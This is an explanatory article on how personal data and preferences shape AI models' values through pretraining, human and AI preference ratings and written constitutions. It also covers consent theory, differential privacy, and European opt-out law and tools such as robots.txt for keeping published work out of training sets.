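# Withholding personal data and preferences from the systems that shape AI values

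## How people's data and preferences reach a model's values

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models that these companies have trained further to answer questions, refuse some requests and keep a certain tone. One model applies much the same standards of conduct to all its users, including when it refuses a dangerous request and how it corrects people who are wrong. These shared standards are the model's collective AI values. Companies set them partly through their own decisions and partly from data and judgments that many people supply, often without knowing it.

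A patient who once described an illness on a forum may want that post removed from the training data. Someone else may have nothing private to protect but refuse to help a company make its product more agreeable. What each can achieve depends on which of five main routes the contribution takes: public text, comparisons by paid raters, users' own conversations and clicks, public consultations, or documents in which companies write down the values they intend.

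### Public text

Training starts with pretraining. The developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Nobody marks any of the text as good or bad, and the result is not yet an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B after pretraining. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model produces the right name and then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and facts about the calendar.

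Text carries moral views. Advice columns and newspaper comment sections are full of praise and blame, and a model that predicts such text well has to reproduce the patterns in it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants for its model in words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", because Anthropic expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text it was trained on. A single writer's influence is tiny and very hard to locate in the model's weights.

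### Ratings and the reward model

Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers and learns the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning adjusts the model toward what people like, which is largely a matter of style and hard-to-quantify preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a calculation is right or a piece of code works, so people's tastes have little influence. Opinions can also enter through the example answers, but individual preferences enter most directly through preference fine-tuning, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

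Suppose a user writes that her father wants to stop chemotherapy and asks how to change his mind. Answer A suggests asking the father first what he hopes for. Answer B lists arguments for carrying on with treatment. A paid rater reads both and picks A. The record of that choice is preference data, and the developer uses many such records to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small added part that turns an answer into a single score, r. The scores have to fit this formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

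P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is −0.3, and the formula yields a probability of 43% for the rater's choice, A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.85, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the scores move to 1.0 for A and −0.5 for B, the probability rises to 82% and the penalty falls to 0.20. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them without the rater's involvement, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

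The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A reward model therefore has no absolute measure of a good answer, only an ordering that depends on the comparisons used to train it. The basic formula also has no term for who made those comparisons. If 100 raters see the two chemotherapy answers and 70 choose A, the best fit is a gap between the scores of ln(70/30), about 0.85. If one of the 30 dissenters refuses to take part, the gap grows to 0.88, and the predicted preference for A moves from 70% to 70.7%. If 20 of them refuse, the gap is 1.95 and the prediction is 87.5%. One refusal has little effect, but 20 make the raters look far more united than they are, and each refusal gives the remaining raters a larger share of the decision.

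Such shifts in the mix of opinions do reach the finished model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models of seven to eight billion parameters in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, including 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans. From these they built training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then trained the models in five ways, combining supervised fine-tuning with two other common methods.

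When asked reworded questions from the training set, the models gave the views of the group that had supplied more of the training answers even more often than that group's share of those answers. They also favored that group on questions outside the training set, but less strongly. Reasoning before answering mostly removed this exaggeration, and the models' answers then reflected the mix of opinions in the training set almost in proportion.

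The training stage at which opinions enter also matters. Liu and colleagues gave models a strong leaning and then tried to remove it. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers worked. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, left the leaning nearly intact when the answers were balanced, and removed it only when a clear majority of answers came from the opposing group. The models were small, and multiple-choice survey answers show only a small part of how a model behaves, so the direction of these effects is more likely than their size to hold for large commercial models.

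Ordinary users supply the same kind of material as paid raters. A thumbs-up under an answer is a rating, and a company may also train on the conversation itself, depending on its settings and the user's choices. Public consultations are less direct, because a company asks a group of people which principles a model should follow and then decides what to do with the replies.

### Written values and AI graders

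In the chemotherapy example, a person chose between A and B. A language model now often makes that choice, guided by a written document, in large part because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while the same judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent.

The method goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In the first stage, the model drafts an answer, then criticises and revises it against principles from a written list, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the final version. In the second stage, a language model receives a prompt, two answers and a principle, and selects the answer that fits the principle better. These selections replace the rater's. Given a principle about respecting a patient's own decisions, the language model would presumably pick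 A, and the rest of the process, including the formula, would stay the same.

Anthropic extended the idea with Claude 3, the first model to go through what the company calls character training. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the company's description of the procedure. Claude generates messages relevant to a character trait and writes several replies to each that show the trait. Claude, not a human rater, then ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait, and Anthropic trains a preference model (also called a reward model) on the rankings.

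The leading developers have since described written documents as central to how they shape a model. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and gave it an even more central role in training than earlier versions had. Claude uses the text to produce many kinds of synthetic training data, including conversations, model responses and rankings of possible responses, and Anthropic can train future versions of Claude on all of it. Carlsmith (2026), one of the constitution's two lead authors, gave his personal view in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that using such documents to create and grade training data is more important than giving them to the model as instructions.

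OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a target that the company trains toward and evaluates against. The same day, Guo and Wolfe released tests of how well models follow it (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). OpenAI keeps exact training recipes out of the Spec because they may change even when the desired behaviour does not. According to Lambert, OpenAI has trained reasoning models such as o1 with deliberative alignment, a method in which the model refers to written policies.

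Graders can also work from a rubric, a list of criteria for a single prompt. In one recipe that Lambert reproduces, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each science question and assigns a weight to each criterion. Developers use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a program can't check. The preference that counts here is that of whoever wrote the instructions for the rubric.

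Few people write these documents. According to Askell and colleagues, Amanda Askell wrote most of the constitution, several Claude models commented on drafts and supplied some first-draft text, and 16 named people outside Anthropic gave detailed feedback. At OpenAI, dozens of employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, and anyone in the company can propose a change. OpenAI also says public feedback has led to many changes, so outsiders can add their views, but someone who has never commented has no contribution to withdraw.

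It is hard to say how much of a model's values still comes from individual preferences, because Anthropic's announcement lists the kinds of synthetic data without their proportions, and OpenAI's account describes intended behaviour, not the make-up of the training data. Lambert says AI feedback has not fully replaced human data. Some research finds that the best results come from sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model, and many companies regard their human data as a major technical advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgments are consistent but biased. On this evidence, the written document probably settles more of the broad principles than any group of raters does, at least at Anthropic, and raters keep most of their influence in cases that are hard or that the document doesn't cover.

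AI graders still depend on other people's data, however. A grader's sense of "harmful" or "respectful" comes from the text in its pretraining and from any ratings used to train it afterwards. Liu and colleagues trained small "student" models on the output of larger "teacher" models that had taken on a political or other group leaning. The students acquired the leaning even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A person who withholds their data from a new model may therefore still influence it through an older model that was trained on their data.

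### Three things a person may want to withhold

A hospice nurse who blogs under her own name and rates chatbot answers for pay may want to withhold facts about herself, such as her workplace or a diagnosis she once mentioned. She may want to withhold her essays because she wrote them for readers, not for a company's product. Or she may want to withhold her influence on the model's values. Her essays and ratings both favour telling dying patients the truth, and she may not want a company to use her judgment to decide how a chatbot talks to millions of people.

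A company can respect one of these wishes and ignore the others. If it strips her name and workplace from the essays before training, it still uses her prose and her views. If it drops the essays altogether, it still trains the reward model on her ratings, and her opinions still appear in the training text wherever colleagues quote her. If she stops rating but keeps blogging, the company loses only her comparisons.

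Success also means something different in each case. Withholding a fact succeeds if the model cannot reveal or infer it. Withholding the essays succeeds if the company never trained on them or has removed their effect. Success is harder to define for influence. The natural standard is a model that behaves as it would have without her, but nobody can observe that model without training it. If thousands of nurses share her view, the models trained with and without her may be indistinguishable. If few do, her absence moves the model toward the people she disagrees with, as the refusals in the chemotherapy example did, so leaving in protest at a model's values can make them worse by her own standards.

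How far can a person withhold facts, work and influence from the systems that shape a model's values? Can the people who combine many preferences into one model honour a right to leave when those who remain set the standard for everyone, including those who left?

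## Setting a standard for a meaningful refusal

Medical research has detailed rules for asking people to contribute to something that mainly benefits others, and for letting them withdraw. These rules are fairly recent. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, quote ancient Hippocratic advice that physicians should "conceal most things from the patient". The Nuremberg Code followed the medical atrocities of World War II, and since the 1970s bioethicists have worked out that consent is valid when the patient is able to decide, has enough information and chooses freely.

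Researchers must obtain informed consent in advance, and HHS, the US health department, also expects them to help people understand the information they are given. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last amended in 2024) requires researchers to tell each person in plain language about the aims, risks and funding. They must also mention the right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time without reprisal, and a patient's refusal must never affect their care.

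Withdrawing from a study doesn't necessarily remove the data already collected. In guidance from 2010, the US Department of Health and Human Services gives the example of a lung cancer patient who joins a trial of up to six monthly rounds of chemotherapy and leaves after the second because of side effects. The researchers must stop the experimental treatment. Unless the patient agrees to follow-up, they must also stop scanning and interviewing the patient and consulting medical records for the study. But they may keep and analyse the data they already have, even if it identifies the patient, provided the analysis falls within the approved plan. They can delete the data if the patient asks, but they don't have to. In trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, data collected before the withdrawal must stay in the database, according to the National Institutes of Health, the main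 US agency for medical research.

Many clinical trial participants can't have their data erased when they withdraw, because erasing it would undermine the trial's scientific validity. If everyone who suffered side effects removed their records, the drug would look safer than it is, much as the raters in the chemotherapy example seemed to agree more once 20 dissenters had refused. A person who wants an AI company to erase an old contribution is therefore asking for more than many trial participants can demand.

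AI training departs from the medical model of consent before anyone tries to withdraw. Researchers talk to patients before enrolling them in a trial, but a crawler copies a blog without telling its author. Pistilli and Trevelin treat this as part of a "scope problem". The problem also affects people who know about the training and agree to it, because they can't foresee how their data will be used. A voice actor may license recordings to train a model for audiobooks, and that model could later produce hate speech or a political endorsement in the actor's voice. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe a "temporality problem", which is that people consent at one moment, but the effects of their data remain in the model's weights and can pass to later models through generated text.

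Trials also keep old data, but an independent ethics committee has approved the research and can suspend it. Researchers also need the committee's approval to reuse stored data when they cannot practicably ask for consent. AI companies generally don't need such approval for a training set.

The comparison with medicine doesn't always favour the person who refuses, though. Under US research rules, as HHS describes them, researchers don't need consent to reuse identifiable information that is publicly available, so a university could study the hospice nurse's blog without asking her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is strict about consent, which must be a clear affirmative act and can be withdrawn at any time. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, as Pistilli and Trevelin point out, and much of the data that reaches a model gets there without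 anyone's consent.

### When silence counts as consent

Political philosophers have long argued about silence of this kind, because hardly anyone has expressly agreed to obey a government. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argued that people consent tacitly by enjoying anything within a government's territory, whether they own land there, take a lodging for a week or merely travel on the highway. The obligation this creates "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so an owner who gives up the land is free to join another country, while someone who has expressly consented is bound permanently.

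Terms of service often treat using a chatbot as agreeing to its conditions, much as Locke treated travelling on a highway as consenting to a country's laws. But such terms go further than Locke did, because his traveller owes nothing after leaving the country, while conversations that a company has already used for training can go on affecting the model after the user closes the account.

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied in 1748 that staying in a country shows consent only if people believe the matter depends on their choice. He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would have to leap into the ocean to leave it. Remaining aboard does not show that the man consents to the captain's rule. Hume thought the truest tacit consent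 came from a foreigner who already knows a country's ruler and laws when he settles there.

Someone who wrote on a patients' forum in 2009 resembles the sleeping passenger, because they could hardly have refused a use that did not yet exist. Someone who reads the data settings before a first conversation is more like the foreigner. Quitting a chatbot is far less serious than drowning, but the consequences of refusing vary a great deal. A novelist can switch to another chatbot more easily than an office worker can refuse the one an employer has chosen, and a blogger who puts everything behind a password may lose most of her readers.

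Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, but argued that because it is so rare, there must be others, so a government without it could still be legitimate. An AI company could similarly argue that its model's values may be good standards even if nobody agreed to them. That would defend the values, but it wouldn't show that the people whose data shaped them had consented.

Silence can still count as consent under the right conditions. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) imagines a chairman who moves next week's board meeting from Thursday to Tuesday at eight and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has consented. Their silence counts because they know the chairman is asking for their consent, know how to object, have a reasonable time to do so, and can tell when that time is over. Objecting is also easy and has no terrible consequences.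 Silence would not count as consent if the only way to object were to cut off an arm at the elbow, but it would if members were merely nervous about speaking to the chairman.

An opt-out setting could meet these conditions. The company would have to tell users about it prominently, give them time to use it before training starts, and state the deadline. The setting would have to be easy to find, and users who opted out would have to keep access to the service. A notice deep in a long policy fails because most people never learn they have a choice. If a crawler collected a writer's old posts without warning, the writer had no chance to object beforehand.

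A company might answer that people who benefit from others' ratings owe ratings in return. Simmons accepts that taking benefits may create obligations of fairness or gratitude, but thinks Locke mistook such obligations for consent. The fairness argument has some force against a regular user of a free chatbot, less against a paying customer, and almost none against a blogger who has never used a chatbot.

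### Exit and voice

Even someone with a fair chance to refuse may do better to stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an institution that is getting worse. People can exit, as when members quit a badly led union or parents take their children out of a public school, or they can use their voice by complaining, campaigning or voting to change the institution. A credible threat to leave gives complaints more force. But if the people who care most about quality leave first, the institution loses its best critics.

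In AI training, it is hard to choose exit (withdrawing) or voice (protesting) without affecting the other. A thumbs-down is both a complaint and preference data, so a user who refuses all training gives up one way of protesting. Exit is also incomplete. Hirschman observed that parents who choose a private school still live in a society that the public schools help to shape. Similarly, a nurse who stops blogging and rating chatbot answers will still meet patients whose families have asked a chatbot whether to tell them the truth. She can still comment on a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, though the company decides what to do with her comment.

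### The five tests

These arguments suggest five tests of whether a refusal is meaningful. The list is this reference's own synthesis and does not come from any law or ethical code.

| Test | The refusal passes if | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | the person knows about the use, how to refuse and by when | The nurse first hears of the training after it has finished |
| Affordable | refusing is easy and costs her nothing important | She can refuse only by giving up a tool that her job requires |
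| Obeyed | everyone who collects or holds the data does as she asked | A crawler copies her blog despite her objection |
| Effective on the model | the model behaves much as it would have without her data | The company deletes her essays but keeps the model it trained on them |
| Not undone by prediction | other people's data do not reveal or replace what she withheld | A model infers her diagnosis from what others have written |

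The tests of information and cost draw on Simmons's conditions, Hume's peasant and the medical rule against reprisals. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, gives a modern version of the peasant's problem, in which people who give up smartphones to protect their data may lose touch with their community. Obeying a refusal is a minimum requirement in medicine, where researchers must stop collecting data once a patient has fully withdrawn.

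Requiring a refusal to affect the model goes further than medicine does. This is justified because a company can profit for years from a model trained on an essay, even after deleting the file. The prediction test responds to another of Kane's points, that companies can fill a gap in one app's data with data from other apps. For example, someone may turn off location tracking on social media but leave it on for a ride-hailing service.

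A refusal can fail a test without the company being at fault. If a model can guess the nurse's diagnosis from what other patients freely wrote, her diagnosis isn't private, even though the company may have kept every promise it made to her. Which test matters most depends on what a person wants to withhold. Someone hiding a fact cares most about whether the model can predict it, while someone keeping an essay out of training cares most about whether the company obeyed the refusal. For someone who wants to withhold influence, the effect on the model matters most, and checking it requires a way to measure influence.

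### Measuring withheld influence

Comparing one model trained with the nurse's data and one trained without them would not be enough, because training involves chance. Two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. The better comparison is between probabilities: how likely is each outcome with her data, and how likely without them? Differential privacy limits the difference. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, as *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) recounts. In its strict form, a training procedure has to satisfy both of these conditions:

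P(outcome with you) ≤ exp(ε) × P(outcome without you)

P(outcome without you) ≤ exp(ε) × P(outcome with you)

The guarantee must hold for every possible outcome and every person, whatever the rest of the dataset contains. The number ε (epsilon) sets its strength, and smaller values are stricter. At ε = 0, nobody's data could affect the result, so the model would learn nothing from the dataset. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can multiply or divide the chance of any outcome by at most exp(ε), which is about 1.11. Suppose that without the nurse's data there is a 10% chance that the finished model advises families to hide a diagnosis from a dying patient. Her data can raise that chance to at most about 11% or lower it to no less than about 9%.

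The meaning of ε depends on which datasets a developer compares. In *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025), the two datasets differ by the addition or removal of one person's data, which is the right comparison for a refusal. In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022), one entry changes and the number of entries stays the same. Under the first definition, that change takes a removal and an addition, so the limit is 2ε. Both papers also use a looser form of the guarantee, which adds a small allowance, δ (delta), to the right-hand side.

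The simplest way to meet the strict conditions is to add noise. Suppose 70 of 100 raters chose the answer that suggests asking the father what he hopes for, and the company wants to publish that count. One rater can change it by at most one. The company adds a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10, which makes numbers near zero the most likely. A published figure of 72 is only 1.11 times as likely with a true count of 70 as with 69, so readers can learn very little from it about whether any one rater took part.

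The average error is ten votes, which is large for a group of 100 raters but negligible for 100,000. An analyst can therefore learn a lot about a large population but almost nothing about any one member. Developers usually train neural networks this way by capping how far each contribution can move the weights in one step, then adding noise to that step.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one contribution. If it covers single essays at ε = 0.1 and the nurse has published 500, the limit for all of them together is exp(50), a 22-digit number that is too large to be a useful limit. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), the standard version protects everything that one user contributes. It restricts how well an outside observer could tell whether that user took part, with everyone else's participation held fixed.

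Groups get a weaker guarantee for the same reason. *Differentially-Private Sublinear-Time Clustering* (2021) gives the example of a family in a health survey. If the limit for one person is ε, the limit for a group of g people is g × ε. With ε = 0.1, ten nurses together can change any probability by a factor of at most exp(1), or 2.72. They could raise the 10% chance of the bad advice to 27%, or lower it to 3.7%. For 100 nurses the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is practically meaningless.

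These are upper limits, and a group's real influence may be far below them. Random sampling can also lower the limit. If a developer trains on a random 1% of contributors, the chance that more than one of the ten nurses is included is about 0.4%. Their joint influence then stays within the factor of 1.11, plus 0.4 percentage points to allow for that chance.

### Whether one refusal matters

*Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* quotes a promise that Dwork and Aaron Roth make to people who allow the use of their data: "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise". A company could use this promise to argue against letting people leave. If the model would be almost the same without the nurse's data, refusing gains her almost nothing. The same limit means that including her data made almost no difference to the model, so she also can't easily object that the company is using her judgment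 to steer millions of conversations.

If a refusal is judged by its effect on the model, a company that trains with differential privacy and a small ε for each person comes close to passing the test for everyone, including people who never asked to be left out. Without such training, there is no guaranteed limit on one person's influence, and a model may memorise an unusual sentence word for word. This argument assumes that a refusal matters only through its effect on the model.

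People vote in elections that one ballot won't decide and boycott shops that won't notice, partly to express what they think and partly to avoid taking part in something they consider wrong. The second motive gives the company a reason to honor the nurse's refusal, since training on her essays makes her a contributor against her will, however little they change the model. It is a weaker reason to demand expensive changes to a finished model. As a protest, changing a setting would go almost unnoticed, and a public letter would express her view better even if she didn't withdraw her data.

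A right over one's own work doesn't depend on the effects of using that work. Simmons defines consent as giving someone a special right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. If a neighbour takes a bicycle at night without asking and returns it undamaged, the owner has lost nothing but still has a legitimate complaint. Where such a right exists, it seems to be the strongest reply to the company. The nurse has a good claim over private conversations, an arguable one over published essays and a weak one over ratings she sold. It is hard to see how she could have a similar right over influence itself, because nobody can forbid others to learn from their opinions.

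Another reply is that a group can have influence even when each member has little. In the chemotherapy example, one refusal hardly changed the prediction, but 20 changed it a great deal. If each of the 20 decides that refusing is pointless, the group gives up that influence. This is a good reason to withdraw with others, but not alone. It doesn't show that withdrawing is wise, however, because the 20 raters' withdrawal moved the result further from their own view. They would gain only if the company needed their ratings enough to offer something for their return.

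## Keeping published work out of training sets

The hospice nurse's published essays are in principle the easiest to protect of everything she might withhold, because she can refuse before a developer copies them. If an essay never enters a training set, nobody has to delete it later or repair a finished model. But she has to refuse in a form that a crawler can read, on every site where the essay appears, before the crawler arrives.

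### The European opt-out

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a commercial AI developer, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the directive's definition of text and data mining, which covers any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information. Rightholders can opt out under Article 4(3) by expressly reserving the use in an appropriate manner, such as a machine-readable notice for material online. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations.

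EU law doesn't settle what form a valid notice must take, and Lawenda (2026) found in *Who sets the consent signal?* that countries have set different rules. Germany accepts only machine-readable reservations for online works, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia prescribes no form.

The leading German case concerns Robert Kneschke, a photographer who licensed a picture to an agency. LAION, a Hamburg association, used a watermarked copy from the agency's website in building a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. In 2024 a regional court remarked in passing that a reservation of rights in ordinary language might count as machine-readable. The appeal court dismissed Kneschke's claim in December 2025 and found the plain-language reservation insufficient, as heise online reported in *AI Training*. The appeal court also held that LAION could rely on a separate exception for scientific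 research, which rightholders can't opt out of. Hogan Lovells, in *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*, calls this exception broad and unrestricted. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case in September and will rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

In the EU Court of Justice's first generative AI case, the Hungarian web publisher Like Company is suing Google. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, advised them not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the company's articles. He added that the mining exception generally permits such training, according to the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a German trade report, adds that he regards robots.txt as a suitable way to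 refuse. He would also accept a reservation in a site's terms of service if current crawlers can reliably understand it. That condition may be easy to meet, since language models can read a terms page, and his position is more generous than the Hamburg ruling. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and Szpunar described some of his views on training as provisional.

A common standard would remove much of this uncertainty. Lawenda notes that the European Commission consulted on reservation protocols from December 2025 to January 2026 but had published no list of accepted ones by October. That month Creative Commons, the organisation behind the well-known open licences, submitted *Key Issues* (2026) to the Commission, calling for a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs.

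### Six ways to refuse

| Tool | Who must act | Who must obey | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | Whoever controls the site's files | The operator of each crawler | It covers one site and often only the crawlers it names |
| TDM Reservation Protocol | The site's operator, through a file, page header or tag | Developers who mine the site | Hardly any sites use it |
| Content Signals | The site's operator or platform, through an extra line in robots.txt | Operators whose crawlers recognise the line | Some software discards lines it doesn't recognise |
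| Network-level blocking | The site's owner, usually through a paid or free service | Nobody, since the server refuses the request | Disguised crawlers get through |
| Registry of refused works | The author or an agent, for each work | Developers, by checking their data against it | Edited copies are hard to match, and the EU has no official registry |
| Terms of service | The site's owner | Developers, under contract or copyright law | Crawlers may not read them, and legal opinion is divided |

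The nurse could put these lines in a robots.txt file on her blog:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first group turns away GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers train on. A list like this goes out of date whenever a company launches a new crawler. It may also be too narrow legally. Lawenda cites a 2024 Amsterdam court ruling that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers did not sufficiently reserve rights against a news-monitoring service.

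The second group is meant to solve the problem of endless lists, and its name belongs to no actual crawler. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that the four companies have agreed to treat a group with this name as the site's preference about AI training. Sasson (2026) writes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that existing files don't count, because a rule addressed to all crawlers never matches the new name. When Sasson wrote, on 1 November, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did not yet honour the signal. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the scheme voluntary and says it aims to implement it in the coming months.

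The companies will interpret the signal differently. According to Rijo, Google will also exclude pages with the signal from the live lookups that Gemini uses to ground its answers, so a site that refuses training there will lose some visibility.

Network-level blocking doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation. A service such as Cloudflare, which relays traffic between websites and their visitors, recognises a crawler and refuses to send it the page. KIberblick reports Szpunar's view that a developer who gets around such a barrier also loses the protection of the mining exception. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimated that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites were blocking two of Anthropic's crawler names in October 2024. But Google uses the same crawler for its search engine and for AI training, so a site that blocks it disappears from Google's search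 results. To refuse only the training, the owner has to name a dummy crawler, Google-Extended, in robots.txt. Site owners therefore do best to use both network-level blocking and robots.txt, as Liu, Luo and colleagues recommend.

The other tools matter less in practice. Lawenda found that the TDM Reservation Protocol was the main mechanism in at most 1.73% of opt-outs in any country, and estimated that under 0.1% of reachable sites in each country opt out in their terms of service. In Germany, where about two-thirds of sites link to a terms page, counting sites that opt out only there would raise the number of opt-outs by about 5%.

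### Who sets the signal

A website's opt-out may come from its platform or hosting company rather than its owner. To separate the two, in October 2026 Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl, and reached 3,445,751 sites. Lawenda then compared each site's robots.txt with the templates of known platforms and hosting companies, and looked for identical files on different sites. To check the results, Lawenda had a language model label 300 sites without access to them, and its labels matched on whether the site opted out in 299 cases.

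Of the sites surveyed, 45,837, or 1.33%, opted out of AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Most of the gap comes from Shoptet, a company that runs online shops for merchants and writes their robots.txt files, so it doesn't show that Czechs care more about AI training. Archived copies show that a line refusing AI training appeared in the files of 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, and Shoptet's help pages confirm that the line is the default. Without it, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%, and the Slovak rate would have been 0.88% instead of 2.94%.

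Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies account for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones, but 15% to 20% in the other three countries. These defaults work because few owners change them. At the Polish platform IdoSell, where merchants must change a setting to let AI crawlers in, 95.2% of shops keep them out. Shoptet's default covers 60% to 67% of its shops in its three main markets. Where owners must turn on the opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of a vendor's sites have it on, and at the website builder Squarespace 0.19% do.

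Some of the remaining opt-outs are not personal decisions either. Among the files that looked unique to one site, software generated 43% of those that Lawenda had labelled.

The true opt-out rates are probably somewhat higher. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a list made from its data leaves out most sites that block its crawler. Lawenda tested this with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the complete Slovak registry and found that 4.30% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The list had missed about a third of the refusals. Network-level blocks are also missing because they don't appear in the files Lawenda collected. Popular sites refuse far more often than others, which affects whose writing remains available for training.

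The law hasn't settled whether a default counts as the owner's refusal. In the Kneschke case, the appeal court credited the photographer with the agency's reservation, but the two had a contract about that picture. By Simmons's conditions for silence, a merchant who never opened the settings page has refused nothing, just as someone who never saw a buried notice has agreed to nothing. However, a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken inclusion. A merchant who wanted to be included can change the setting before the next crawl, but it's hard to remove a writer's text from a trained model. That seems a good reason to prefer refusal as the default wherever nobody has asked the owner. Asking is better still, and Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains for their choice since July 2025.

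Low use of optional settings doesn't necessarily mean that most people don't mind, because few artists use them even though most want protection. Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, recruited largely through professional networks, and found that over 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers from their sites, yet 59% had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites, including 293 on Squarespace. Only 17% of the Squarespace sites had used the one-click setting to refuse AI crawlers, though that is many times the rate Lawenda found among Squarespace sites in general.

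Many of the artists had no such button. More than three-quarters of the sites ran on eight hosting services, and of those, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly. ArtStation, which hosted a fifth of the sites, gave customers no control over the file. Carbonmade, a smaller service, refused two AI crawlers on behalf of all its customers.

### Whether crawlers obey

Liu, Luo and colleagues also built two small websites and recorded visits for six months from September 2024. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting from the researchers. Seven obeyed the file, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Common Crawl's crawler. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but fetched the pages anyway. The ninth, which fetches pages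 for ChatGPT users, visited once without checking the file, although it complied when the researchers tested it directly.

Smaller assistants did much worse. Of 23 outside services that fetch web pages for chatbot users, one read and followed the file, and 20 never read it. These services fetch pages to answer questions, not to build training sets, but the text can still end up in training data if the chatbot's owner trains on conversations.

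These results are better than most of the artists expected. They are probably accurate for the best-known training crawlers, but they cover only crawlers that identified themselves accurately. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some malicious bots posed as crawlers with wider access. Server logs also can't show what happens to a page after a crawler fetches it, or whether a developer who stayed away got the same text from someone else.

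### Copies and other people's platforms

Most of these tools cover only the copy at a particular web address, but the nurse wants to protect her essay wherever it appears. If a colleague pastes it into a forum, the forum's robots.txt applies to that copy. If Common Crawl saved the essay in 2022, adding a line to her blog in 2026 doesn't remove it from the archive. European law refers to works that the rightholder has reserved, so her refusal may well extend to copies in principle, but a crawler on the forum has no way to detect it.

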